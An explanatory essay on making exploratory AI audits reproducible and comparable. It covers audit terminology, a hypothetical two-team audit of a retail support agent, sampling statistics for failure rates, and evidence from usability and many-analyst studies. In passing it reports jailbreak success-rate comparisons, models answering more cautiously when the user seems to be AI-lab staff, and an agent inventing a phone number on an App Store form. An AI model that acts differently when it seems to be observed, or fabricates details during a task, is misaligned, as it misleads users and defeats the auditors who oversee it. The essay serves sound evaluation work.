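# Making exploratory AI audits reproducible and comparable across teams

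## What an exploratory AI audit is

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system and reports on it to the company that built it, a regulator, customers or the public. In some audits, the auditors know before they start which harms they are looking for, which tests they will run and what score counts as a failure. In an exploratory audit, they decide some of this as they go. They begin with a general worry, for instance that a chatbot might mislead people who depend on it, and what they see in the first days shapes what they test next and what they consider a problem.

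Auditors explore because current AI systems do too many things for anyone to list in advance how they might go wrong. But exploration also makes the results harder to use. If two teams run the same scripted test and get very different numbers, probably someone made a mistake or the system changed, but if they explore the same system and find different problems, the reason is much less clear. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

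### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance

Evaluation is the loosest of these words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the companies that build the most capable models, uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations that operate them. The same paper defines an audit more narrowly: a qualified party works systematically from evidence to give other people confidence that a claim is true or that a company meets a standard. Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs or find weaknesses. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study of people who do assurance work, adopts the British government's definition of assurance: measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. On that definition, audits and red-teaming are both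 kinds of assurance.

In practice, people use these terms interchangeably. Groves and colleagues note that many use "audit" as a synonym for "assurance". *Audit Cards* (2025) defines audits as formalised evaluations of AI models, which leaves out the company behind the model. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordinary users looking for harms in an image generator, uses the word more loosely to mean repeatedly giving an algorithm inputs and observing its outputs. In an interview with Lawfare, Elliot Jones reserves "audit" for work where everyone knows from the start what they are testing against. Jones says an evaluation can be as open-ended as giving an expert a system and seeing what they manage in ten hours.

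In Jones's usage, "exploratory audit" is close to a contradiction. The phrase is still useful because an auditor, unlike an expert who spends ten hours with a system out of curiosity, has a duty to report how they spent the time.

"Red-teaming" also has two meanings, which Bogen (2025) distinguishes in *Assessing AI*. Sometimes it means looking for harms nobody has foreseen, which calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to try what they like. Sometimes it means checking whether a particular safeguard works, which is better done by specialists, perhaps with a fixed protocol. So when a company reports that it red-teamed a product, readers still don't know which kind of testing it did.

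### Four scopes of inquiry

*Assessing AI* is Bogen's January 2025 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington. It classifies assessments by two dimensions rather than by label. The first is how independent the examiner is of the company. The second, the scope of inquiry, is how much the examiner has specified before starting. Scope is a continuous scale, which the report divides into four bands.

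An exploratory inquiry starts from known risks but isn't limited to them. For example, OpenAI asked GPT-4o's red-teamers to discover what the model could do, look for novel risks, and stress-test existing safeguards.

In a structured inquiry, testers look for a predefined list of harms but can usually choose their own methods. At a public red-teaming event at DEFCON, a hacking conference, testers were given 21 categories, including defamatory information, political misinformation and bad maths.

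A focused inquiry studies one harm using several methods. One example is research on pretrial risk assessment tools, software that advises courts on whether to release a defendant before trial. Researchers started with statistical tests and developed a fuller account of how these tools perpetuate unfairness.

A specific inquiry measures one thing against one standard. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires providers of automated hiring tools to commission an independent measurement of the "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one demographic group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

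Two auditors with the same applicant data should get the same ratio, 0.6, and anyone can compare it with another vendor's. In a talk a few months later, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) called the New York audits excellent for comparing organisations but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. A tool could score well on the ratio and still mark down everyone with a gap in their employment history, and an auditor who computed only the ratio would miss this.

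### The case for exploring, and the case against

The main argument for exploration is that it can find harms nobody had thought to list. Bogen describes a hospital that was introducing an AI-powered healthcare system. An open-ended study by the developers and social scientists showed how much depended on the nurses, who interpreted the system's recommendations and passed them on. A test of the model's accuracy would have missed this. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that users change their behaviour in response to a deployed system's outputs and use the system in ways its makers never intended, so a benchmark gives only a narrow view.

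*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) extends this point to chatbots that adapt to the individual user. It argues that some harms exist only within an ongoing interaction, and that a person's idea of harm can change over time. For example, someone might enjoy food recommendations tailored to their culture and later find them reductive. This is a position paper with no measurements, and it sets aside cases nearly everyone agrees on, such as slurs. Its reasoning seems right for the more ambiguous cases, which no checklist written in advance will cover well.

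Ready-made lists may also narrow what people look for. When Deng and colleagues gave 11 novice testers a catalogue of known harms and a sample report, two of them tried only the first few examples and based most of their own prompts on those. An industry practitioner had seen the same thing in company projects. This evidence is thin, but it is consistent with what one would expect.

Bogen also describes the drawbacks of exploration. Exploratory work usually lacks a sampling plan or experimental controls, and without a standard method, auditors struggle to show that they did enough or that their conclusions hold. A developer who dislikes a finding can call it cherry-picked. For the same reason, a report of no problems with, say, medical advice is almost no evidence that the system handles medical questions well, since the auditors may not have asked many. Open-ended work is also expensive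 and may divert money from known problems.

The second objection is that whoever runs an exploratory assessment can steer it. They have wide freedom to decide which risks matter, so they can avoid or play down topics that would embarrass their own product, then cite the incomplete assessment to justify a release. This looks like the more serious of the two objections, because a sceptic can often check a doubtful finding by trying the same prompts again, but can't tell from the list of findings which topics the auditors quietly dropped.

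Despite both objections, people in the field have not given up exploration. *Frontier AI Auditing* says every audit should apply predefined criteria, but it also calls loosely structured red-teaming essential for discovering new kinds of failure and says auditors should be free to change their scope midway. Bogen recommends using exploratory work to inform specific tests, with the threshold for concern set before each test runs. That is sensible, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging the exploratory work itself.

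### How the work goes

In an exploratory audit, auditors pick a question and probe the system, then repeatedly revise the question based on what they notice and probe again. They often also revise the criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether a behaviour counts as a problem and how serious it is.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes people doing this in detail. Three employees of a technology company each spent half an hour looking for questions that a question-answering bot got wrong, thinking aloud as they went. The bot ran on GPT-3, which is long obsolete, but the auditors' behaviour matters more here than the bot's.

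Their opening questions came from whatever they happened to notice. One had a children's maths textbook nearby and began with simple sums. Another noticed that the bot sometimes repeated the question as its answer, created a folder for that failure and planned to look for more. The same person suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic, and kept adding terms such as "+ 5" to a sum until it failed. By then, the bot's answers had led from "what does this bot get wrong?" to a much narrower question.

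The criterion was also hard to apply. The organisers had defined a failure as an answer that is highly likely to be false. When asked to compare iPhones with Android phones, the bot replied that it depends, and then leaned towards the iPhone. It is unclear whether that answer is false. The participants marked cases like this as "not sure", on average about 6 of the 47 tests that each of them saved. An auditor who has to reach a verdict on these cases must make the definition more precise, and some earlier verdicts may then no longer fit it.

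Testers sometimes notice a pattern before they have a criterion for judging it. In the study by Deng and colleagues, one tester compared images for "rich people" and "poor people" and saw that the poor people were all dressed in the same style, but could not say why this was a problem. The workflow proposed in the study allows for this. After exploring, inspecting and reflecting, a tester writes a report. Other people discuss and verify it, and anyone can go back to exploring as a result of the discussion.

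A weakness of the loop is that people look for evidence of what they already believe. In the 2023 study, two of the three participants who tested the bot did not save the sums it got right, so their notes show that it fails at arithmetic but not how often.

### Two teams, one agent

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-support agent, a language model that can answer customers' questions, look up their orders and issue refunds. Two competent teams, A and B, each spend ten days auditing it for harm to users, without seeing the other's work. Team A reports 12 problems and Team B reports 10. Only 4 problems appear in both reports, so the teams have found 18 distinct problems, 14 of which appear in only one report.

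Each problem is a finding, a recorded claim that the agent behaves in a stated way under stated conditions, together with the evidence for it. The two sets of findings could differ so much because the teams tested different versions of the system, had different access to it, looked in different places, used different criteria, or made different judgements.

The retailer may have switched to a newer model or reworded the agent's instructions between Team A's audit and Team B's. Bogen points out that outside assessors may not realise when a frequently updated system has changed significantly.

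The teams may also have had different access levels, meaning different permissions to query, inspect, read and publish. Perhaps Team A used the same chat window as any customer, while Team B could read the agent's instructions and past conversations. Krywko describes August 2026 work by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be, and answer more cautiously when the user seems to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but a team that logs in with a staff account may still see slightly different behavior than customers do.

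The teams may instead have looked in different places. In ten days, a team can try only a small fraction of what customers might ask, and Team A may have spent the time on refunds while Team B posed as confused or elderly customers. In the 2023 study *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, six people sorted their tests into 27 topics of their own making, and only 2 of those overlapped. Each person had half an hour, and the group was split between two different systems, so this is at best weak evidence that auditors look in different places. Chance also matters, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If a request produces a failure in one conversation out of 50, a team that tries it ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of missing the failure.

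Different criteria could explain the gap even if both teams had read the same conversations. Suppose the agent truthfully tells a customer that the refund deadline has passed but doesn't mention that the customer could file a complaint. Team A reports this because it counts harmful omissions, while Team B doesn't report it because it counts only false statements.

When the difference is one of judgement, the teams share a rule but apply it differently. Both agree that pressuring a customer is a harm, and both read the same transcript (the full log of an interaction, including prompts, outputs and tool calls), in which the agent offers a voucher three times instead of a refund. One team considers this pressure, while the other considers it persistence. Cha argues that even two users from the same demographic group can reasonably interpret the same output in opposite ways, and there is no obvious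 reason why auditors would be different.

Several of these causes could apply at once, and only some would mean that anyone had made a mistake. Readers can't tell which causes apply from two lists of problems alone.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the reader. The agent's developer can treat the reports as 18 leads, try to trigger each problem and fix the real ones, so for the developer the disagreement is mostly helpful. A regulator considering action against the retailer needs to know which of the 14 unshared findings would survive a challenge from the company's own experts. A certifier, who vouches that the agent meets some standard, needs to know whether another team would have reached the same verdict. If not, companies can shop around for the most lenient auditor, a danger that *Frontier AI Auditing* expects wherever auditing standards become too flexible. A buyer who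 is choosing between this agent and a rival product in which a third team found 7 problems needs to know whether the difference between 12 and 7 comes from the products or the auditors.

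## What it means to reproduce or compare an audit

Team B audited the same agent as Team A and returned a mostly different list. The retailer might conclude that Team A's audit is not reproducible, and Team A might reply that nobody has tried to reproduce it. Both could be right, because people use "reproducible" in several ways.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

Measurement science has the most careful definitions of repeatability and reproducibility. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), an international standard for laboratories, defines precision as how closely independent results agree under stated conditions. Repeatability is precision when one operator measures identical items with the same method and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when different operators in different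 places, with different equipment, apply the same method to identical items. One technician who measures the lead in a water sample five times in a morning might get values within 1% of each other, while ten laboratories testing water from the same bottle might differ by 10%.

Applied to audits, repeatability is how close the results are when the same team repeats the work under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how close they are when a different team does the work. These definitions fit audits imperfectly because the ISO standard covers only methods that produce a single number on a continuous scale, and assumes that everyone measures exactly the same item in the same way. An exploratory audit produces a list of findings, the agent may change from week to week, and each team invents part of its method as it works.

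The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, is less strict. It allows procedures to differ in its definition of reproducibility conditions, and asks people to specify which conditions changed and which did not. Auditors could start doing this now. Readers would learn far more from "A different team, using the same chat window but a newer model and its own choice of tests, found 4 of the 12 problems again" than from "the audit did not reproduce".

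Other fields use the words differently. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the original data and code, and replicability as getting consistent results from new data. ACM, the main professional society for computer scientists, applies different definitions to the papers it publishes. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team reproduces a result using the original experimental setup, or replicates it using a setup it built itself. Until 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round.

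If Team B recounts the failures in Team A's saved transcripts, the National Academies would call that reproduction. If Team B sends Team A's prompts to the agent again, ACM would still call it reproduction, but the National Academies would call it replication, since the answers are new data. If Team B starts from scratch, both would call it replication. The National Academies add that a failure to replicate need not mean anyone did something wrong, because it can reveal an unknown source of variation. For example, two audit teams that disagree might learn that the agent treats staff accounts differently from customers' accounts.

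Agreement between results also doesn't make them correct. In *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, Kong and Cao (2026) built an automated audit that looks for redundant elements on websites. They fixed the AI model, the prompt and the browser settings so that anyone could repeat it. The two small models they tried produced recurring outputs, but one often failed to support its judgements with evidence from the page, and the other echoed parts of its input instead of filling in the requested form. Kong and Cao withheld both models' scores. Many current AI audits are not yet repeatable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes current risk measurement as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

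Two audits are comparable if a reader can treat a difference between their results as a difference between the systems. In physical measurement, comparability comes from a shared reference. Under the definition in JCGM's *2.46 metrological comparability of measurement results*, the distance from Paris to London is comparable with the distance from the Earth to the Moon because both trace back to the metre. Audit findings have no such reference, and even numerical results in AI testing often lack one. The catalogue *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) shows that different benchmarks use the same familiar names, such as "safety score", for results with different units, judges and methods of averaging.

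A buyer who has a report of 12 problems for one agent and 7 for its rival can't tell how much of the difference comes from the agents. Team B found 10 problems where Team A found 12, so changing the team can change the count, and nobody knows how much a third team would have changed it. The buyer would learn more if one team audited both agents with the same brief, time and access, and more still if a second team did the same. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft new edition of the JCGM's vocabulary, may eventually offer auditors better terms. It adds a chapter on classifying things rather than measuring quantities, which is closer to what auditors do when they report a finding, and the chapter has an entry on when such classifications are comparable.

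### Reproducing the process, a finding or the verdict

A second team can try to reproduce an audit's process, one of its findings or its overall verdict, and succeeding at one doesn't guarantee the others.

Suppose Team A saw the agent promise a refund that the retailer's policy forbids, and failed the agent. Team B uses Team A's notes to send the same prompts in the same order. This time the agent makes no such promise, and Team B passes it. Team B has reproduced the process, but not the finding or the verdict.

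Suppose Team B never sees those notes. It takes a different approach, posing as a confused customer, and gets the agent to make the same false promise. Team B considers this a minor fault because staff check every refund before paying it, so it passes the agent. Team B has reproduced the finding, but not the process or the verdict.

Finally, both teams might fail the agent for different reasons, Team A because of the false promise and Team B because the agent reveals other customers' addresses.

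In 2016, Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis drew a similar distinction for science between reproducing methods, results and inferences. *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017), Scientifically Sound's summary of their paper, points out that scientists can draw the same conclusion from different studies, or different conclusions from the same data.

A developer mostly needs a second audit to reproduce the findings, and a certifier mostly needs it to reproduce the verdict. Anyone who suspects the auditors of dropping awkward topics needs to follow the process. Nobody can repeat an exploratory process exactly, because each step depends on the agent's previous answer and the agent may answer differently the second time. But a second team can retrace the recorded steps and see why the auditors took them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly doesn't aim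 for identical reports, since professional judgement can legitimately differ. It calls for auditors to document scope, assumptions, evidence, access limits and criteria so that the differences are explicit and defensible.

Verdicts are in some ways the least informative part of an audit to reproduce, because two auditors who fail every agent will agree perfectly. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports a similar problem in AI agents that make credit decisions, where an agent's decisions could be perfectly reproducible even though it had lost the ability to tell one case from another. A verdict can also change when the underlying score barely does. In one of Han's experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the original refusal.

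Verdicts are also usually the part of an audit that outsiders can check least. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper, argues that reproducibility falls as claims become more consequential. A claim that a model is safe enough is harder to check than a benchmark score. Part of this difficulty is unavoidable, because "safe enough" includes a judgement about acceptable risk, which rerunning the audit can't settle. But a second team can separate that judgement from the factual claims it depends on, and check those claims.

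### Three kinds of claim

An audit report makes three kinds of factual claims: that something can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that it does not happen. These claims need very different evidence.

One genuine example is enough to show that an agent can behave in a certain way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call red-teaming of this kind an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism of red-teaming statistics. To check the claim, a second team must establish that the transcript is complete, that it came from this agent in the stated configuration, and that the behaviour meets the stated criterion. The team should also try to trigger the behaviour again, but failing to do so is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks. If the agent makes false promises in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing none in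 20 independent runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The team would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

More runs won't help if the agent has changed. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to restore the old version, even if the retailer changed nothing itself. Han found the same problem with past credit decisions. The original transcript still shows that the old agent could fail, but it is little evidence about the new one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors attach validity conditions to every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds.

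A claim that "this happens at rate r" needs a defined population of inputs, a rule for what counts as a failure, and a stated unit. To reproduce it, a second team must draw a fresh sample from the same population, apply the same rule, and check whether the two rates agree within sampling error.

The unit of measurement alone can greatly change the result. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The first had succeeded on 89% of requests and the second on 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

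Two audit teams can report different failure rates for the same agent if they run and score its scenarios differently. Suppose the agent misleads the customer in 2% of conversations in every refund scenario. If Team A runs each scenario 20 times and counts it as failed when any run fails, it should expect a failure rate of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If Team B runs each scenario once, it should expect 2%. Both results would be correct, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think one team had made a mistake.

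*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a long-superseded model. The report gave 4 harmful cases out of 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can tell how many prompts produced a harmful response, but not how many responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

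Using the same judge does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers half the time, and an automated judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge wrongly flags harmless answers more often for one system, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60% for that system and 46% for the other.

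Once two teams are measuring the same thing, they can test for agreement by checking whether their results differ by less than a chosen multiple of the uncertainty in the difference. IUPAC's dictionary of chemistry terms lists this as *metrological compatibility of measurement results*. For example, if Team A sees 12 failures in 200 independent conversations (6%) and Team B sees 6 in 200 (3%), the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points. The 3-point gap is within two standard errors, so although Team A's rate is twice as high, these samples give no good reason to think that the underlying rates differ.

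Sampling can put an upper limit on a failure rate, but it cannot prove the claim "this does not happen." If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So a team that sees none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day could still fail almost 100 times a day within that limit. The "rule of three" approximates the limit after n clean runs as 3/n. Kaur calculates that lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 runs.

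A clean result can still be good evidence when the failure is fairly common. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean runs multiply the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. The same 520 runs multiply the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3, which is very weak evidence.

The limit applies only to the kind of input that the team sampled. A limit based on 300 clean conversations about refunds in English doesn't apply to complaints in Spanish. Standard tests can also be quite unlike real use. When Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The comparison covered only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send.

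The runs must also be independent, which is the condition exploratory audits have the most trouble meeting. If Team A's 300 conversations are really 30 scenarios with 10 variants each, and variants of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, they provide less information than 300 separate scenarios. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each scenario, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. That leaves about 158 effective runs and a limit of about 2% instead of 1%.

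Exploration is a worse problem than clustering. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. This seems right, because the prompts aren't a sample of anything, and a wrong turn at the third prompt may have wasted the other 97. So an exploratory team that tried 300 prompts and saw no privacy leak can't claim the 1% limit. To claim it, the team has to run a confirmatory test, fixing the criterion, sample and analysis before it sees the results.

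A second team can refute "this does not happen" with a single verified counterexample. To support the claim, the team needs another sample without the failure and some reason to believe the tests would have caught it. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a system known to have the fault and measuring how often the procedure finds it. For the customer-support agent, the retailer could plant a leak in a test copy and see whether the auditors catch it. They should also run the procedure on a copy known to have no leak, because a procedure that always reports a leak would catch every planted one too.

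### How much two lists of findings should overlap

Finding overlap is the number of findings that two teams share, divided by the total number of distinct findings from both teams. Teams A and B share 4 findings out of 18, so their overlap is 22%. Inter-rater agreement is different because it measures how often people give the same label to material they have all seen, whereas Team A may never have seen the conversations behind Team B's findings.

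An overlap of 22% doesn't by itself show that either team did bad work. Suppose each team finds half of all the problems, independently of the other. On average, they would have a quarter of the problems in common (0.5 × 0.5) and would find three quarters between them, so the expected overlap is 0.25 / 0.75, or about a third. More generally, if each team independently finds a proportion p of the problems, the expected overlap is about p / (2 − p). An expected overlap of 22% therefore corresponds to each team finding 36% of the problems on average, and for an expected overlap of 80%, each would have to find 89%. Low overlap is common in other fields too. Kong and Cao note that usability evaluators who apply the same method to the same interface can find markedly different problems.

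Overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many problems neither team found. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then make a second catch and count how many have marks. Here, Team A's 12 problems are the first catch and Team B's 10 are the second, with 4 problems on both lists. If Team B's problems are a fair sample of all the problems, then Team A found about 40% of the total, which gives a Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 12 / 0.4 = 30 problems. The teams found 18 distinct problems, so about 12 remain.

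With only 4 shared findings, the estimate is very uncertain. A common correction for small samples lowers it from 30 to about 28, with a rough 95% interval that runs from the 18 problems already found up to about 41. It also depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail:

- **The teams work independently.** If both start from the same list of known attacks, they will share more findings than chance would produce, and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the work, with Team A on refunds and Team B on vulnerable customers, they will share fewer and the estimate will be too high.
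- **All problems are equally easy to find.** Usually some are obvious and others obscure, and both teams find the obvious ones. Suppose there are really 60 problems: 20 that each team has a 50% chance of finding, and 40 that each has a 5% chance of finding. Each team would expect to find 12, and they would share about 5, giving an estimate of about 28, less than half the truth. The error goes the other way if the problems that are easy for one team are hard for the other, perhaps because only one of them can read the agent's instructions.
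- **Someone can reliably tell when two findings are the same.** If the teams described one further shared problem in such different words that nobody noticed the match, the correct count is 5 shared findings and the estimate falls from 30 to 24. If one of the 4 matches is mistaken, the estimate rises to 40. Missed matches therefore make the estimate too high, and false matches make it too low.
- **The findings are real and the system stays the same.** False alarms that only one team reports make the estimate too high. So do problems that existed only in the version one team tested.

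When two teams have the same brief and access, and their findings are matched carefully, differences in how easy the problems are to find are probably the hardest of these to avoid. Those differences make the estimate more likely to be too low than too high. An estimate of "about 12 unseen problems" is therefore a good reason for the retailer to keep looking, even after it has found 12 more.

High overlap doesn't prove that the audits were good either. Two teams that ran the same published list of attack prompts might return identical reports and miss every problem the list doesn't cover.

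## What happens when several teams examine the same thing

Teams A and B had 22% of their findings in common. Whether that is unusually low depends on how much real teams agree when they examine the same thing. Usability researchers have studied this since the 1990s, and social scientists and AI researchers have since run similar comparisons. Many of these studies held something fixed, such as the material or the question, so they also give some idea of why teams disagree.

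### Usability evaluators

Usability evaluators look for places where a product confuses or obstructs its users. Usability evaluation is probably the older practice most similar to exploratory auditing, because evaluators start without a list of problems and largely decide for themselves what counts as one.

In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of three common usability evaluation methods. In a thinking-aloud study, the evaluator watches people use the product while they say what they are thinking. In a heuristic evaluation, the evaluator inspects the product against general design principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, the evaluator works through a task step by step, asking each time whether a user would know what to do. With each method, evaluators of the same product found markedly different problems, a result known as the evaluator effect. Average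 agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among both experienced and novice evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems. It remained substantial even with the cognitive walkthrough, which has a strict procedure.

Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute disagreement among evaluators to vagueness. Evaluators with only a vague idea of what users want to do will test different tasks. Vague procedures lead to anchoring, where an early impression steers the rest of the work, and vague criteria let evaluators accept almost anything as a problem. Teams A and B were exposed to all three problems because their brief to look for "harm to users" didn't specify which customers to imitate, how to divide up ten days, or whether an omission counted.

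In 1998, Rolf Molich began a series of comparisons in which several teams independently evaluated the same product, mostly with methods and tasks they chose themselves. In the fourth comparison, 17 professional teams examined a hotel's website and reported 340 different problems. Of these, 205 each appeared in only one team's report, including 61 that were serious or critical. So the fact that only one audit team reports a severe problem is little reason to doubt it.

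In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 agreement figures from this literature. Each is the finding overlap averaged over every pair of evaluators in a study. The median was 27%, so the 22% overlap between Teams A and B is fairly ordinary.

Sauro's table marks ten results for which the evaluators all watched the same users, either live or on video. Their median is about 50%, compared with 17% for the other 23. (Sauro counts nine and puts their median at 59%.) The studies differ in other ways too, so the shared sessions may not account for the whole gap. But it looks as if much of the disagreement arises because evaluators see different things happen, and a good deal remains even when they watch the same sessions.

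Two studies show that evaluators still report different problems when they watch the same recorded sessions. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same four videotapes. Of the 93 problems the evaluators found between them, 20% were found by all four and 46% by only one. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals in two groups. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems their group found. For problems that at least one person had called serious or critical, the share was 50% in one group and 40% in the other.

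The professionals also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% in one group and 30% in the other were rated critical by one person and minor by another. This matters for audits because a verdict often depends on the most severe finding.

All these figures depend on someone deciding which problems are the same, and people disagree about that as well. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators test a product and then match up the problems they had found, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement was roughly 40% whoever did the matching, but the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest that there may be no single correct matching. If so, the count of 4 shared findings in the retailer's case depends partly on who compared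 the two reports. According to Sauro, only one of the studies behind the 33 figures explained how its researchers decided that two problems were the same.

The retailer could use the recorded-session design to find out why its reports differ. Each team would read the other's transcripts and list the problems it finds. If Team B reports most of Team A's findings from the transcripts, the teams had mainly looked in different places. If it reports few of them, the teams differ over what counts as a problem, or one of them reads less carefully.

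### One dataset, many analysts

Auditors produce their own evidence as they explore, so some disagreement is likely. But experts can disagree widely even when they have the same data and question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team had the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the players with the darkest skin. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

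The teams reached these results after commenting on each other's methods and doing a second round of analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues found that none of the factors they checked explained the spread: the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, or other analysts' ratings of their work. They did find that the teams had used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors that an analysis takes into account, such as a player's position.

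One likely reason for so many combinations is that the question has several reasonable readings, and different teams adopted different ones. The literal reading is whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards for any reason, which a simple comparison of rates would answer. If the question is about bias, analysts need to find out whether referees treat players differently when everything else is equal, so they have to adjust for factors such as position and playing time. When analysts settle on this second reading and define it precisely, even hundreds of different models fitted to the same data give a much narrower range of results.

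"Does this agent harm users?" is at least as ambiguous as the question about red cards. Teams A and B would probably agree more if the retailer asked a narrower question, such as "Does the agent ever tell customers they have fewer rights than the refund policy gives them?" But narrowing the question makes the work less exploratory, and the teams might no longer notice that the agent reveals other customers' addresses.

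A clear question may not be enough, though. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, research teams who tested one hypothesis on the same data again came to widely different conclusions. The organisers coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but those decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. Perhaps many small choices interact in ways that a list can't capture. Even with good records of what each audit team did, an outsider may still be unable to say which step made their results differ.

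The red-card study was not an isolated case. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested the consistency of its decisions by having two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun. The second figure is higher because conferences reject most papers. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, and 12 of these are the same. The committees then disagree about 26 papers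 and agree about 74, but a paper that one committee accepts has only about an even chance with the other. A certifier who passes few products could have the same problem, so the share of passed products that would pass again is a more useful figure than the overall agreement rate.

### Long tasks judged by reading logs

Some recent AI evaluations closely resemble exploratory audits. Researchers give an AI agent one long, realistic task, help it past incidental obstacles, and then read the logs to see how it behaved. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call these open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They think such tests can reveal abilities and failures that benchmarks miss, but they acknowledge that researchers can afford only a few runs, so chance differences between runs can exceed the differences between agents. Groups that run nominally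 similar tests can also get results that can't be compared.

The researchers' own first test shows how much the results depend on who reads the logs. They asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, a model that newer ones have since replaced, to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but the researchers had to step in five times. They counted only one of these as the agent's fault, because it had lost track of some login details. Another was a crash in the software that ran the agent, which they classed as an infrastructure problem, though they say this was a judgement call. A stricter team could have read the same log and counted the crash as a second failure by the agent.

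The log also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. Nobody noticed until later, and Apple approved the app anyway, so a team that checked only the outcome would have missed the invented number.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state exactly which capability they are testing, record every human intervention, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent as it works, rehearse beforehand and report costs. They surveyed earlier open-world evaluations and found that almost all had left out something important of this kind. Stating the capability would have helped with a well-known experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. People judged the same compiler by different criteria. Enthusiasts were impressed that agents could write one at all, while critics compared it with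 what a competent engineer would produce and were unimpressed.

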